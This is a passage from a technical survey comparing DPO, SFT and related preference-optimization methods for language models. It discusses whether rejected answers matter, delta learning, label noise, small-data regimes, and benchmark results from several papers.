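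Other work looks for practical pessimistic methods. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes that some earlier algorithms with single-policy guarantees were impossible to implement because they required confidence sets for the reward and a worst-case search over those sets. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid confidence sets by training a policy and a model against each other, much as in step 1 of RPO's derivation. They tested the method on continuous control tasks, not on language models.

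*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes PEPO, which has a single-policy guarantee for finite sets of prompts and responses. In the fast-rate version, the number of pairs required grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. For 100 prompts with ten possible responses each, that factor is 10,000. Free-form text has far more possible responses, so the guarantee is of little use there.

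Some limits also hold whatever loss is chosen. Huang and colleagues show that if preferences need not follow the Bradley-Terry model, data that cover a single policy are not enough. For any algorithm and any number of pairs, a constant gap remains on some problem. Even for DPO's usual setting, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound for every method that learns only from pairs sampled from the initial policy. The bound depends on coverage and on the dimension of the problem, so an imitation term or a different divergence may use the existing pairs better but cannot supply information that the pairs lack.

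## Is the rejected answer needed at all?

A preference pair gives a model an example of a good answer and a comparison between that answer and a worse one. SFT on the preferred answers uses only the example. If it worked as well as DPO, developers could stop collecting rejected answers. Two papers from 2025 report training the same open model but reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether SFT matches DPO.

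### Four runs that separate the two effects

| Training run | What it tests |
|---|---|
| SFT on the preferred answers | the value of the examples |
| Margin loss alone | the value of the pairs without an imitation term |
| Both, as a sum or one after the other | whether either adds to the other |
| Margin loss on pairs with shuffled labels | the effect of training on this text when the labels carry no information |

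Comparing the SFT and DPO runs does not show whether the rejected answer is needed, because DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer. A gain from DPO could therefore come from the preferred answers, or it could come mainly from the rejected ones, since Cho and colleagues argue that the rejected answer's term can come to dominate the loss.

Shuffling the labels helps show whether the rejected answer is needed. Reversing a random share $p$ of the labels multiplies DPO's average initial update, along the gradient difference $g_w - g_l$, by $1 - 2p$, so the update vanishes at $p = 0.5$. An imitation term would still have an effect there, but it would train the model to copy good and bad answers equally often.

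Few studies include all four runs. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) compares SFT, DPO and SFT followed by DPO. Its printed DPO formula leaves out the reference model, so the experiments may have used a margin without one. Hiss and colleagues ran something close to a shuffled control. When they ranked correct solutions at random, DPO did not change accuracy on GSM8K. When a strong judge ranked the same solutions, accuracy rose, so in that experiment the gain came from the judge's comparisons.

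### The case that preferred answers do most of the work

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, start from the two distributions that produce the data, $\pi_w$ for preferred answers and $\pi_l$ for rejected ones. If the two answers in a pair are independent draws, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

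The result holds without the Bradley-Terry assumption. An answer gains weight if it is more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. When $\beta = 1$ and the reference model wrote the rejected answers, $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the policy equals $\pi_w$, which perfect SFT would also produce. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred answers limits what DPO can achieve. Rejected answers matter less in their account, because two different sets of bad answers can give similar ratios.

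They also analyse a form of online DPO in which the preferred answers stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. When the margin is near zero, the DPO update is close to $\frac{\beta}{2}(g_w - g_l)$. Averaged over the policy's own samples, $g_l$ is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The push against the rejected answers cancels on average, and the push towards the preferred ones remains. The next term in the expansion supplies a KL penalty:

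$$\nabla \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

This is SFT with a weak constraint. The approximation holds only when both $\beta$ and the margin are small, because a pair's gradient shrinks as its margin grows.

#### Varying one answer at a time

Pan and colleagues tested the theory on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had completed SFT but not preference training. They used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public set of conversations. A reward model sorted five answers to each prompt into tiers from best to worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7%.

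| Preferred over rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best over worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best over low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best over medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best over high | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High over worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium over worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low over worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected answer moved the win rate by at most 2.9 points, while changing the preferred answer moved it by 10.7. The contrast is weaker on GSM8K, where all seven UltraFeedback runs scored between 78.6% and 80.8%.

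A further experiment varied the quality of the preferred answers and the size of the gap separately. With the gap roughly constant, raising the preferred answers' average reward score by two or three points added 7.1 to 8.7 points to the win rate. With identical preferred answers, widening the gap by 1.6 reward points added 1.4 points to the win rate in one comparison, and widening it by 3.2 added 0.8 in another. Every dataset in this experiment had a clear gap, so the results do not show that preference training works without one.

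#### SFT against DPO on the same answers

The next table compares SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers with two kinds of DPO. MMLU tests knowledge of academic subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Training | AlpacaEval | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on the best answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
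| Online DPO, best answers fixed | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| Ordinary DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

Online DPO and SFT had similar scores, as the theory predicts. Ordinary DPO beat SFT on all five benchmarks, though by less than a point on AlpacaEval. On the average of the five scores, SFT achieved about 73% of ordinary DPO's gain. The share was 35% on Open Assistant 2, but that percentage is unreliable because DPO gained only two points there.

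Pan and colleagues raised the win rate by mixing in rejected answers that the model itself had written, which fits poorly with the view that rejected answers hardly matter. With 10% of such data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred answers were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Using 20% brought no further gain. The larger rise is bigger than any they got by varying the quality of the rejected answers. Tajwar and colleagues had recommended this kind of data in 2024, in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. It probably helps because lowering the probability of an answer the model actually gives changes its behaviour more than lowering that of an answer it would never give.

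### The case for the comparison

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can learn from pairs in which even the preferred answer is no better than the model's own. They filtered UltraFeedback to remove all answers by models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained two Llama models on the rest. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

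| Model | Before training | SFT on preferred answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT on the preferred answers lowered the 8B model's IFEval score from 78.2 to 59.9, while DPO on pairs containing the same answers raised it to 81.1.

A smaller experiment shows how a model can outperform its teacher models. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on answers with a set number of bold section headings, then counted the headings in its output.

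| Training | Headings in preferred answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Reversing the pairs reversed the effect, and pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing. The model learned to prefer more headings, and because the comparison alone set no limit, it went far beyond the numbers in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO cannot change the probability of an answer that is not in the data, but their proof assumes that each answer's log-ratio can be adjusted separately. In a network, answers share parameters, so the preference for three headings over two extended to answers with dozens.

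In a less artificial test, Geng and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers to 50,000 prompts with those of the 3B Llama model. Training the 8B model with DPO to prefer its own answers raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain from DPO is small, but the drop with reversed pairs shows that it doesn't come merely from preference training on this text.

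#### Matching a recipe with stronger teachers

Geng and colleagues then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model Pan and colleagues used, on about 265,000 pairs. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote each preferred answer and the 1.5B version wrote the rejected one. Geng and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without having a judge compare the two, and GPT-4o agreed 80.5% of the time. The original Tülu 3 pairs use answers from much larger models, rated by GPT-4o.

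| Model | Average of 11 benchmarks | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 57.5 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 57.2 | 71.3 | 31.2 |
| Tülu after DPO, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 78.6 | 42.6 |
| Tülu after DPO, original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 80.4 | 42.6 |

Training on the cheap pairs worked as well as training on the expensive ones. On IFEval, Tülu ended well above the model that wrote the preferred answers, which is good evidence for delta learning. The MATH result is not good evidence, because Qwen was already twice as accurate as Tülu on those problems, and a teacher that is no better on average can be much better at particular tasks. Pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B mostly avoid this problem. The 1.5B model averages only 45.8, yet training on those pairs still raised Tülu's average to 59.3.

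Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models. Larger quality gaps produced larger gains up to a gap of about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that widening an already clear gap adds little.

Training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's answers over those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse than before training and lowered the probability of both answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers were better than what Tülu could write, so DPO trained it away from good behaviour. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which DPO did worse than SFT. Its rejected answers came from a 70B model, and some may have met part of the instructions.

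The difference between two models can also include faults. Qwen 3B is easier than Qwen 1.5B to trick into answering harmful requests. Training Tülu on pairs of their answers lowered its average score for resisting such tricks from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 pairs lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts the two datasets share may explain part of the fall.

#### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

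Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier defined by a list of weights. Each teacher's weights combine the correct direction with errors. Subtracting the weaker teacher's weights from the stronger one's leaves a component in the correct direction. In high dimensions, the teachers' errors are nearly unrelated to the student's, so they seldom reinforce its mistakes. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs can improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

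The possible improvement is small in this example. If the errors are exactly unrelated, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. Training about twice that far loses the gain, because the teachers' errors accumulate. The theorem explains why the direction can be right, but it doesn't explain a six-point rise in Tülu's average.

### When does SFT suit a coding task?

In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), Yin, Ni and colleagues compared the methods on six criteria for good code. They expected SFT to suffice where tests or tools can verify the best solution, as with correctness. They expected SFT followed by DPO to do best on criteria such as speed, where a better solution may always exist.

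They started from 4,500 programming problems and collected solutions from human programmers and from three models with 32 to 34 billion parameters. Pairing good with bad solutions gave roughly 3,000 to 9,000 pairs per criterion. They then trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They also tried a weighted sum, Adaptive Preference Optimization (APO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{APO}} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

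Here $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the weight moves from imitation (SFT) to comparison (DPO) as those probabilities rise. Imitation remains strong even when $\alpha$ is high. At $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of zero, the formula as written pushes the preferred solution up with a strength of 0.1 from the SFT part and 0.045 from the DPO part.

The table shows results averaged over the six models. The security row gives the share of secure outputs on a separate benchmark. The other rows give the percentage of 500 test problems for which at least one of five attempts passed every test and met the criterion.

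| Criterion | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT then DPO | APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 12.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 15.5 |
| Security | 73.0 | 86.8 | 74.6 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| No signs of poor structure | 10.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| Efficiency | 10.5 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 13.4 |
| Low complexity | 4.8 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 14.1 | 14.5 |
| Conciseness | 8.0 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 12.0 | 12.6 |

SFT beat DPO on every criterion. It raised the security average by nearly 14 points, compared with less than two for DPO. The preferred solutions came from people and much larger models, so the model being trained had a lot to learn from them.

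The results support the other half of the hypothesis less well. On the criteria without a verifiable best solution, SFT followed by DPO beat SFT alone only for conciseness, by 0.4 points. Among solutions that passed every test, adding DPO did raise the share of efficient ones for five of the six models and the share of concise ones for all six. However, the models solved fewer problems correctly after DPO.

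### When can both cases be true?

Pan and colleagues' formula predicts both results.

*Example: an answer is either good or bad, and the reference model gives a good one 80% of the time.*

If 95% of the preferred answers are good and the reference model wrote the rejected ones, then at $\beta = 1$ DPO and SFT both produce a policy that gives good answers 95% of the time.

Now suppose that weaker models wrote both answers, and that 60% of the preferred answers and 40% of the rejected ones are good. SFT would lower the policy's share of good answers from 80% to 60%. Good answers are 1.5 times as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones, and bad answers are two thirds as common, so DPO multiplies the odds of a good answer by 2.25. The odds rise from 4 to 9, which raises the share of good answers to 90%. A smaller $\beta$ raises it further. DPO can therefore exceed the quality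 of the preferred answers, even in the theory that Pan and colleagues use to argue that it cannot.

The experiments mostly follow this pattern:

| Preferred answers compared with the model's own | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | large gain | large gain in chat, smaller in code; harm in some runs where the rejected answers were also much better |
| About as good | no gain, or a small loss | gain if the rejected answers are clearly worse |
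| Worse | loss | gain, but less if they are much worse |

Pan and colleagues' best answers probably belong in the top row, since SFT on them nearly tripled the AlpacaEval score. Geng and colleagues' main experiments belong in the lower two rows, because weaker models or the model itself wrote the preferred answers, but most of their 21 Qwen datasets belong in the top row, because models stronger than Tülu wrote the preferred answers. The low-over-worst pairs, which doubled Tülu's AlpacaEval score, are harder to place because Pan and colleagues ran SFT only on the best answers. SFT on the low answers would show whether the model learned from the examples or the comparison.

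The two studies still disagree about how far better preferred answers help. Geng and colleagues found that improving the preferred answers helped little once they matched the model's own level, and that DPO with the 3B model's answers beat SFT on the 72B model's. In Pan and colleagues' runs, the win rate kept rising up to the best tier. The measures differ, since Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks and Pan and colleagues saw their largest effects on AlpacaEval. Tülu had also already received SFT on strong answers, which may have left less to gain from further SFT.

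### Imitating answers worse than the model's own

In the example with weak answers, an imitation term pulls the policy's share of good answers towards 60%, the share among the preferred answers, while the margin loss pulls it towards 90%. The table shows where the combined loss is lowest at $\beta = 1$.

| Imitation push relative to DPO's at the start | Good answers after training |
|---|---|
| none | 90% |
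| 20% | 88% |
| 100% | 80% |
| 200% | 74% |

At a relative push of 100%, the imitation term cancels the whole gain for any $\beta$. The recipes compared earlier range from about 1% to 200%. At $\beta = 0.1$ and a relative push of 10%, as in Pang and colleagues' mathematics recipe, the policy would still give good answers more than 99.9% of the time. The example assumes that training reaches the minimum and that there are only two kinds of answer, so it is a guide to the direction of the effect rather than its size.

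Geng and colleagues tested DPO and SimPO, neither of which has an imitation term, so their results do not show how much of the gain from weak pairs a combined loss would keep. SFT alone reduced performance considerably, which suggests giving the imitation term a small weight or none. A larger weight would suit their 72B-over-14B pairs, because the preferred answers were much better than Tülu's own and DPO was making them less likely. A small imitation term might also have restrained the model that put a heading on nearly every word.

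A developer can find out which situation applies before training by having the model answer a sample of the prompts and grading its answers against the preferred ones. If the results are mixed, the developer could apply the imitation term only to pairs whose preferred answer is graded higher than the model's. Imitating the model's own answers instead can lower performance, since SFT on such answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 1.2 points.

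## What happens when preference pairs are few?

Training on few preference pairs can go wrong in three ways. The model may overfit, learning details of individual pairs that do not carry over to new prompts. Wrong labels may have a large effect, because there are few correct ones to outweigh them. The pairs may also cover too few of the prompts on which people will judge the model. An imitation term helps with some of these problems more than others. The experiments in this section all use on-task pairs.

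### Number of pairs and wrong labels in a toy task

In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) varied the number of pairs and the share of wrong labels separately. Each prompt was a list of ten random words, with the shortest word as the preferred response and the longest as the rejected one. They reversed some of the labels, trained GPT-2 on the pairs, and measured how often it ranked new pairs correctly. The table gives the accuracy after DPO.

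| Pairs | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 30% reversed | 50% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.3% | 69.5% | 67.3% | 57.1% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 74.2% | 66.5% | 56.7% |
| 100 | 84.6% | 78.3% | 68.2% | 55.4% |
| 1,000 | 98.6% | – | – | – |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | – | – | – |

The model learned the rule better from ten clean pairs than from 100 pairs with 30% of the labels reversed. Reversing a share $p$ of the labels shrinks DPO's average initial update by the factor $1-2p$ from the last section, while the random variation in that average shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with the number of pairs $N$. To keep the same ratio of signal to noise, a developer therefore needs roughly $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% and 6 times as many at 30%. At 50%, the average update is zero, so adding pairs doesn't help.

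The error fell unevenly as the number of pairs grew. The theoretical bound given earlier shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, or about threefold for every tenfold increase in pairs. The measured error fell more slowly than that between 10 and 100 pairs, from 26% to 15%, and much faster between 100 and 1,000, to 1.4%. A disappointing result with 100 pairs is therefore a poor guide to the result with 1,000.

ORPO, in which imitation usually outweighs the comparison, learned the rule more slowly than DPO. It reached 71.0% with 100 clean pairs and 83.2% with 1,000. Copying short words teaches the model that short words are likely, but does not directly teach it to rank one word above another. In the runs with up to 100 pairs, ORPO's best learning rate was a hundredth of DPO's, so weaker training may explain part of the gap.

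### Tens to hundreds of pairs: writing sonnets

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* includes one of the smallest preference experiments on real text. The researchers gave GPT-2 (124 million parameters) the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet and had it generate the other eleven. They trained it on the sonnets with SFT, then with DPO, using Shakespeare's lines as the preferred response and the model's own continuation as the rejected one.

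They measured success with chrF, a score for how many short sequences of characters a text shares with the original. They also used it to choose the rejected responses. For each prompt they sampled ten continuations and kept those scoring between 60 and 90, which removed both garbage and near copies. They then built the pairs in three ways:

- **Same sonnets.** The prompts came from the 131 sonnets already used for SFT, and the lowest-scoring continuation that passed the filter became the rejected response. This gave 97 pairs.
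- **Split sonnets.** Half of the sonnets went to SFT and the other half supplied the pairs, so DPO used prompts that the model had not seen. This gave 65 pairs.
- **Several rejections per sonnet.** The split was the same, but up to five continuations of each sonnet became rejected responses. This gave 325 pairs from 65 prompts.

| Pairs | SFT starting point | Best score with DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
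| 97, same sonnets | 41.75 | 41.94 | 0.19 |
| 65, split sonnets | 41.46 | 41.74 | 0.28 |
| 325, several rejections per sonnet | 41.46 | 41.46 | 0 |

The starting points are the final scores minus the reported gains. They differ because, in the last two rows, SFT used only half of the sonnets, so the larger gain does not mean a better model. Using half of the sonnets for SFT and the rest for DPO gave almost exactly the same score as using them all for SFT.

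Training on the largest dataset produced no gain, and the best checkpoint was the one before DPO began. The dataset's 325 pairs contain only 65 prompts and 65 preferred responses, so the additional pairs supplied more rejected responses but no new examples of good poetry.

All of these gains are close to the measurement noise. Sampling from the best SFT model with 20 random seeds gave an average score of 41.86 with a standard deviation of 0.28. The best DPO result is only 0.08 above that average. The development set contained only 12 sonnets and was also used to choose the best training epoch.

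The model's small size also limits the conclusions. After SFT, GPT-2 could imitate Shakespeare's vocabulary but could not sustain a rhyme scheme or an argument, and some of its lines made no sense. DPO changes the relative likelihood of continuations the model can already write, so it brings little improvement if nearly all of them are poor. A model with several billion parameters might gain more from the same 97 pairs. The metric might also miss an improvement, because a good continuation may share little text with Shakespeare's.

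A capable model can also use a few dozen pairs without training on them. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) turns 10 to 50 pairs into written instructions and compares the result with DPO. Across seven datasets, a judge model preferred the answers written under the instructions to DPO's 64% of the time with instructions from 10 pairs, and 62% with instructions from 50. These averages are from the paper's results table, and those in its text are higher. On the smallest dataset, the win rate was 93% with 20 pairs and 27% with 30, so the choice of pairs can matter far more than the number.

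### From 500 to 60,000 pairs in chat

*Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured how DPO improves with more data by training a fine-tuned Mistral 7B on different shares of UltraFeedback and testing it on AlpacaEval 2.0. The last row is Zephyr-beta, a released model that its developers trained separately on the full set, using the same base model and SFT data.

| Pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
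|---|---|---|
| none (SFT only) | 7.58% | 4.72% |
| about 500 | 7.85% | 5.53% |
| about 1,000 | 7.68% | 5.49% |
| 2,000 | 9.03% | 7.68% |
| about 6,000 | 11.37% | 9.32% |
| about 60,000 (Zephyr-beta) | 11.75% | 10.03% |

DPO made almost no difference with up to 1,000 pairs, and most of the gain came between 1,000 and 6,000. Lee and colleagues found a flatter curve. For each of three models, increasing the number of UltraFeedback pairs from 611 to 6,113 raised the length-controlled win rate by about one point.

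Part of the failure with few pairs may be due to undertraining. In Kim, Lee and colleagues' runs, the model received fewer than 50 updates with 500 pairs, compared with more than 500 updates with 6,000 pairs. Lee and colleagues made one pass over 611 pairs in batches of 64, which is about ten updates. They tuned the learning rate, but a DPO run that short can still fail because the model has hardly changed. More passes or larger steps might fix this without new labels.

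More pairs also help less when they come from the same prompts. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reports training a model with DPO on 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs. The larger sets came from sampling more responses to the same prompts, as in the 325-pair sonnet run. All three instruction-following scores changed by less than one point.

#### How large a difference can these tests detect?

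AlpacaEval's standard errors are usually about one point for a model of this kind. If two models have independent errors of that size, their scores must differ by nearly three points for the difference to be unlikely to arise by chance. Comparing the models question by question can lower this threshold, because both answer the same questions.

That calculation covers only the choice of questions, and the choice of training pairs adds further variation. When Kim, Lee and colleagues drew three different sets of 2,000 pairs, DPO's length-controlled win rate ranged from 8.7% to 9.5%, and that of their own method, described below, ranged from 13.8% to 16.4%. Three draws show that a small-data result can shift by two or three points, but they are too few to measure the spread precisely.

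Repeated evaluation can shift the scores too. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a raw win rate of 5.47% for one Mistral model in its main results and 3.73% for the same entry in its table of standard errors. Many of the differences between methods are smaller than this gap of 1.74 percentage points.

### About 600 pairs and 20,000 unpaired answers

Developers who are short of preference labels often have plenty of ordinary question-and-answer data. The method of Lee and colleagues, Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), uses both. It scores each answer by its average log-probability per token:

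$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is SimPO's score, so SSPO needs no reference model. Training on the labelled pairs raises the scores of preferred responses relative to those of rejected ones. SSPO then estimates both distributions of scores and finds the threshold $\delta$ that would misclassify the fewest responses. An unpaired answer above the threshold counts as a winner, and one below it counts as a loser. Apart from a constant weight, the loss on an unpaired answer is

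$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unpaired}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(r-\delta) & \text{if } r > \delta \\ -\log \sigma(\delta - r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Example: with $\beta = 10$, two unpaired answers have average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.2 per token, and the threshold is −10.*

The two answers have scores of −8 and −12, so training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. All of the weight is on the labelled pairs at the start, then gradually moves to the unpaired answers as the scores become more reliable. SSPO also rescales the scores during training, which the example leaves out.

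The method's score is based on log-probability, so it is high for any text the model can easily predict. A correct but unusual answer may therefore fall below the threshold and become even less likely. Using one threshold for every prompt is a strong assumption, because pairs only compare responses to the same prompt and do not show whether a good answer to one question should score higher than a good answer to another.

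Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold separating every winner from every loser exists with high probability if the two groups of scores are far enough apart. When both groups have a standard deviation of one, the theorem guarantees such a threshold for 611 pairs with 95% probability only if the average scores are about nine standard deviations apart. In practice, SSPO needs only a threshold that is right more often than not, and the theorem does not cover this weaker requirement.

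#### What does the SFT term imitate here?

Lee and colleagues used 20,786 answers from UltraChat, a public set of conversations, as their unpaired data. For a fair comparison, they also used these answers to train two simpler methods, DPO+SFT and SimPO+SFT. The SFT term in these baselines therefore imitates the UltraChat answers, whereas the usual imitation term imitates the preferred responses in the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates for Mistral 7B.

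| Training | 611 pairs | 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| SimPO | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| SimPO+SFT | 25.1% | 27.3% |
| DPO+SFT | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |

Nearly all of SSPO's gain over DPO came from the additional UltraChat answers. With 611 pairs, adding those answers to DPO raised the win rate by more than nine points. Labelling them as winners and losers, as SSPO does, added another 0.2 points. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 200 times as many questions as AlpacaEval contains. SSPO also led by about one point on the raw win rate at both sizes, so the pseudo-labels may help a little.

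It is unclear how much the 611 pairs contributed. The formula for DPO+SFT sums the SFT term over tokens and gives it a weight of one. If $\beta$ was 0.1, as in the plain DPO run, then at the start of training the SFT term pushed up the likelihood of the UltraChat answers twenty times as strongly as the DPO term pushed up that of the preferred responses. That would make the run close to plain SFT on UltraChat. The comparison doesn't include a run trained on the UltraChat answers alone, which would have settled the question. The preference labels probably mattered somewhat, because using ten times as many pairs raised the DPO+SFT score by three points.

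SSPO's accuracy on the toy task also calls for caution, because it ranked 75.7% of new pairs correctly even when trained on ten pairs with half of the labels reversed. Those labels contain no information about which word should win, so the model must have got the direction right by luck or from some pattern in the unpaired data. With 100 such pairs, accuracy fell to 56.3%.

### Spreading 2,000 labels over new prompts

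Spread Preference Annotation (SPA), the method of Kim, Lee and colleagues, has the model label its own answers. They first trained the fine-tuned Mistral 7B with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs. The trained model then wrote two answers to each of 8,000 new prompts. To choose between them, they compared the model with its own starting point. The preferred answer was the one with the higher log-ratio

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

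The new pairs were labelled using DPO's implicit reward, so the labels extend whatever the model learned from the first 2,000 pairs. The model was then trained on the new pairs, and the process was repeated with 20,000 and then 30,000 further prompts.

Self-made labels are noisy, so SPA treats some of them as less certain. For the 10% of pairs in which it has the least confidence, it replaces the DPO loss with

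$$-0.9\,\log \sigma(m) - 0.1\,\log \sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is the preference margin. This technique is called label smoothing. Plain DPO keeps widening the margin without limit, but the smoothed loss is lowest at $m = \log 9 \approx 2.2$, where the model is 90% sure of the label.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on 2,000 pairs | 9.03% | 7.68% |
| SPA without label smoothing | 14.41% | 19.91% |
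| SPA | 15.39% | 21.13% |

Most of the gain came from the new prompts and answers. Label smoothing added about a point, which could be chance. The raw win rate rose from below the length-controlled rate to well above it, so the answers probably became longer. A model that labels its own data can amplify a preference for length as well as for quality, because the first 2,000 pairs may contain both.

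SPA covers more prompts but adds no new evidence of what people like. Kim, Lee and colleagues also ran it without any labelled pairs, starting from an instruction-tuned Mistral, and the length-controlled win rate still rose from 10.1% to 11.6%. Some of the benefit therefore comes from what the model learned in earlier training.

The gain was much smaller when Lee and colleagues ran SPA as a baseline on another version of Mistral 7B. With 611 pairs, SPA scored 18.2% and DPO scored 17.0%. SPA's lead was similar with 6,113 pairs. This was not an exact replication, because the starting model, $\beta$ and number of rounds all differed, but it suggests that SPA may not add six points in every setup.

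### About 7,000 pairs: imitation for the close calls

Pang, Zhu and colleagues use imitation only on pairs whose comparison is unreliable. In many preference datasets, a language model has rated both responses. A small difference between the ratings suggests that the label is close to a coin toss, although the preferred response may still be good. Their method, MixDPO, therefore chooses the loss by the size of the difference:

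$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = \begin{cases} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} & \text{if } s_w - s_l \ge \tau \\ -\dfrac{u_w}{|y_w|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the two ratings and $\tau$ is a threshold. Training starts with DPO on the pairs with the largest rating differences and moves on to pairs with smaller differences. It ends with SFT on the preferred responses of the pairs whose difference is below $\tau$.

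The small-data test used Argilla-7k, a mixture of about 7,000 preference pairs from several sources, to train a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. In about half of the pairs, the two responses have ratings less than one point apart. SelectiveDPO, one of the baselines, discards the difficult pairs.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO | 2.90% | 12.17% |
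| SelectiveDPO | 3.59% | 5.22% |
| SimPO | 7.07% | 5.84% |
| MixDPO | 9.23% | 20.62% |

After DPO, the judge chose the model's answers 2.0 points more often, but the length-controlled rate fell 0.8 points below that of the starting model. The most likely reason is that DPO made the answers longer, and the length correction removes the advantage longer answers have with the judge. Pang, Zhu and colleagues likewise credit MixDPO's SFT stage with counteracting a drift towards long answers. But both changes are small enough to be chance, so the safer conclusion is that DPO brought no clear benefit here.

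DPO can succeed with 7,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues nearly doubled Gemma 7B's length-controlled win rate by training it with DPO on a mixture of the same size and kind, and RPO's imitation term added little to that gain. Pang, Zhu and colleagues tried five learning rates on Argilla-7k but kept $\beta$ at 0.01, a weak constraint for pairs with uncertain labels.

#### How robust is MixDPO?

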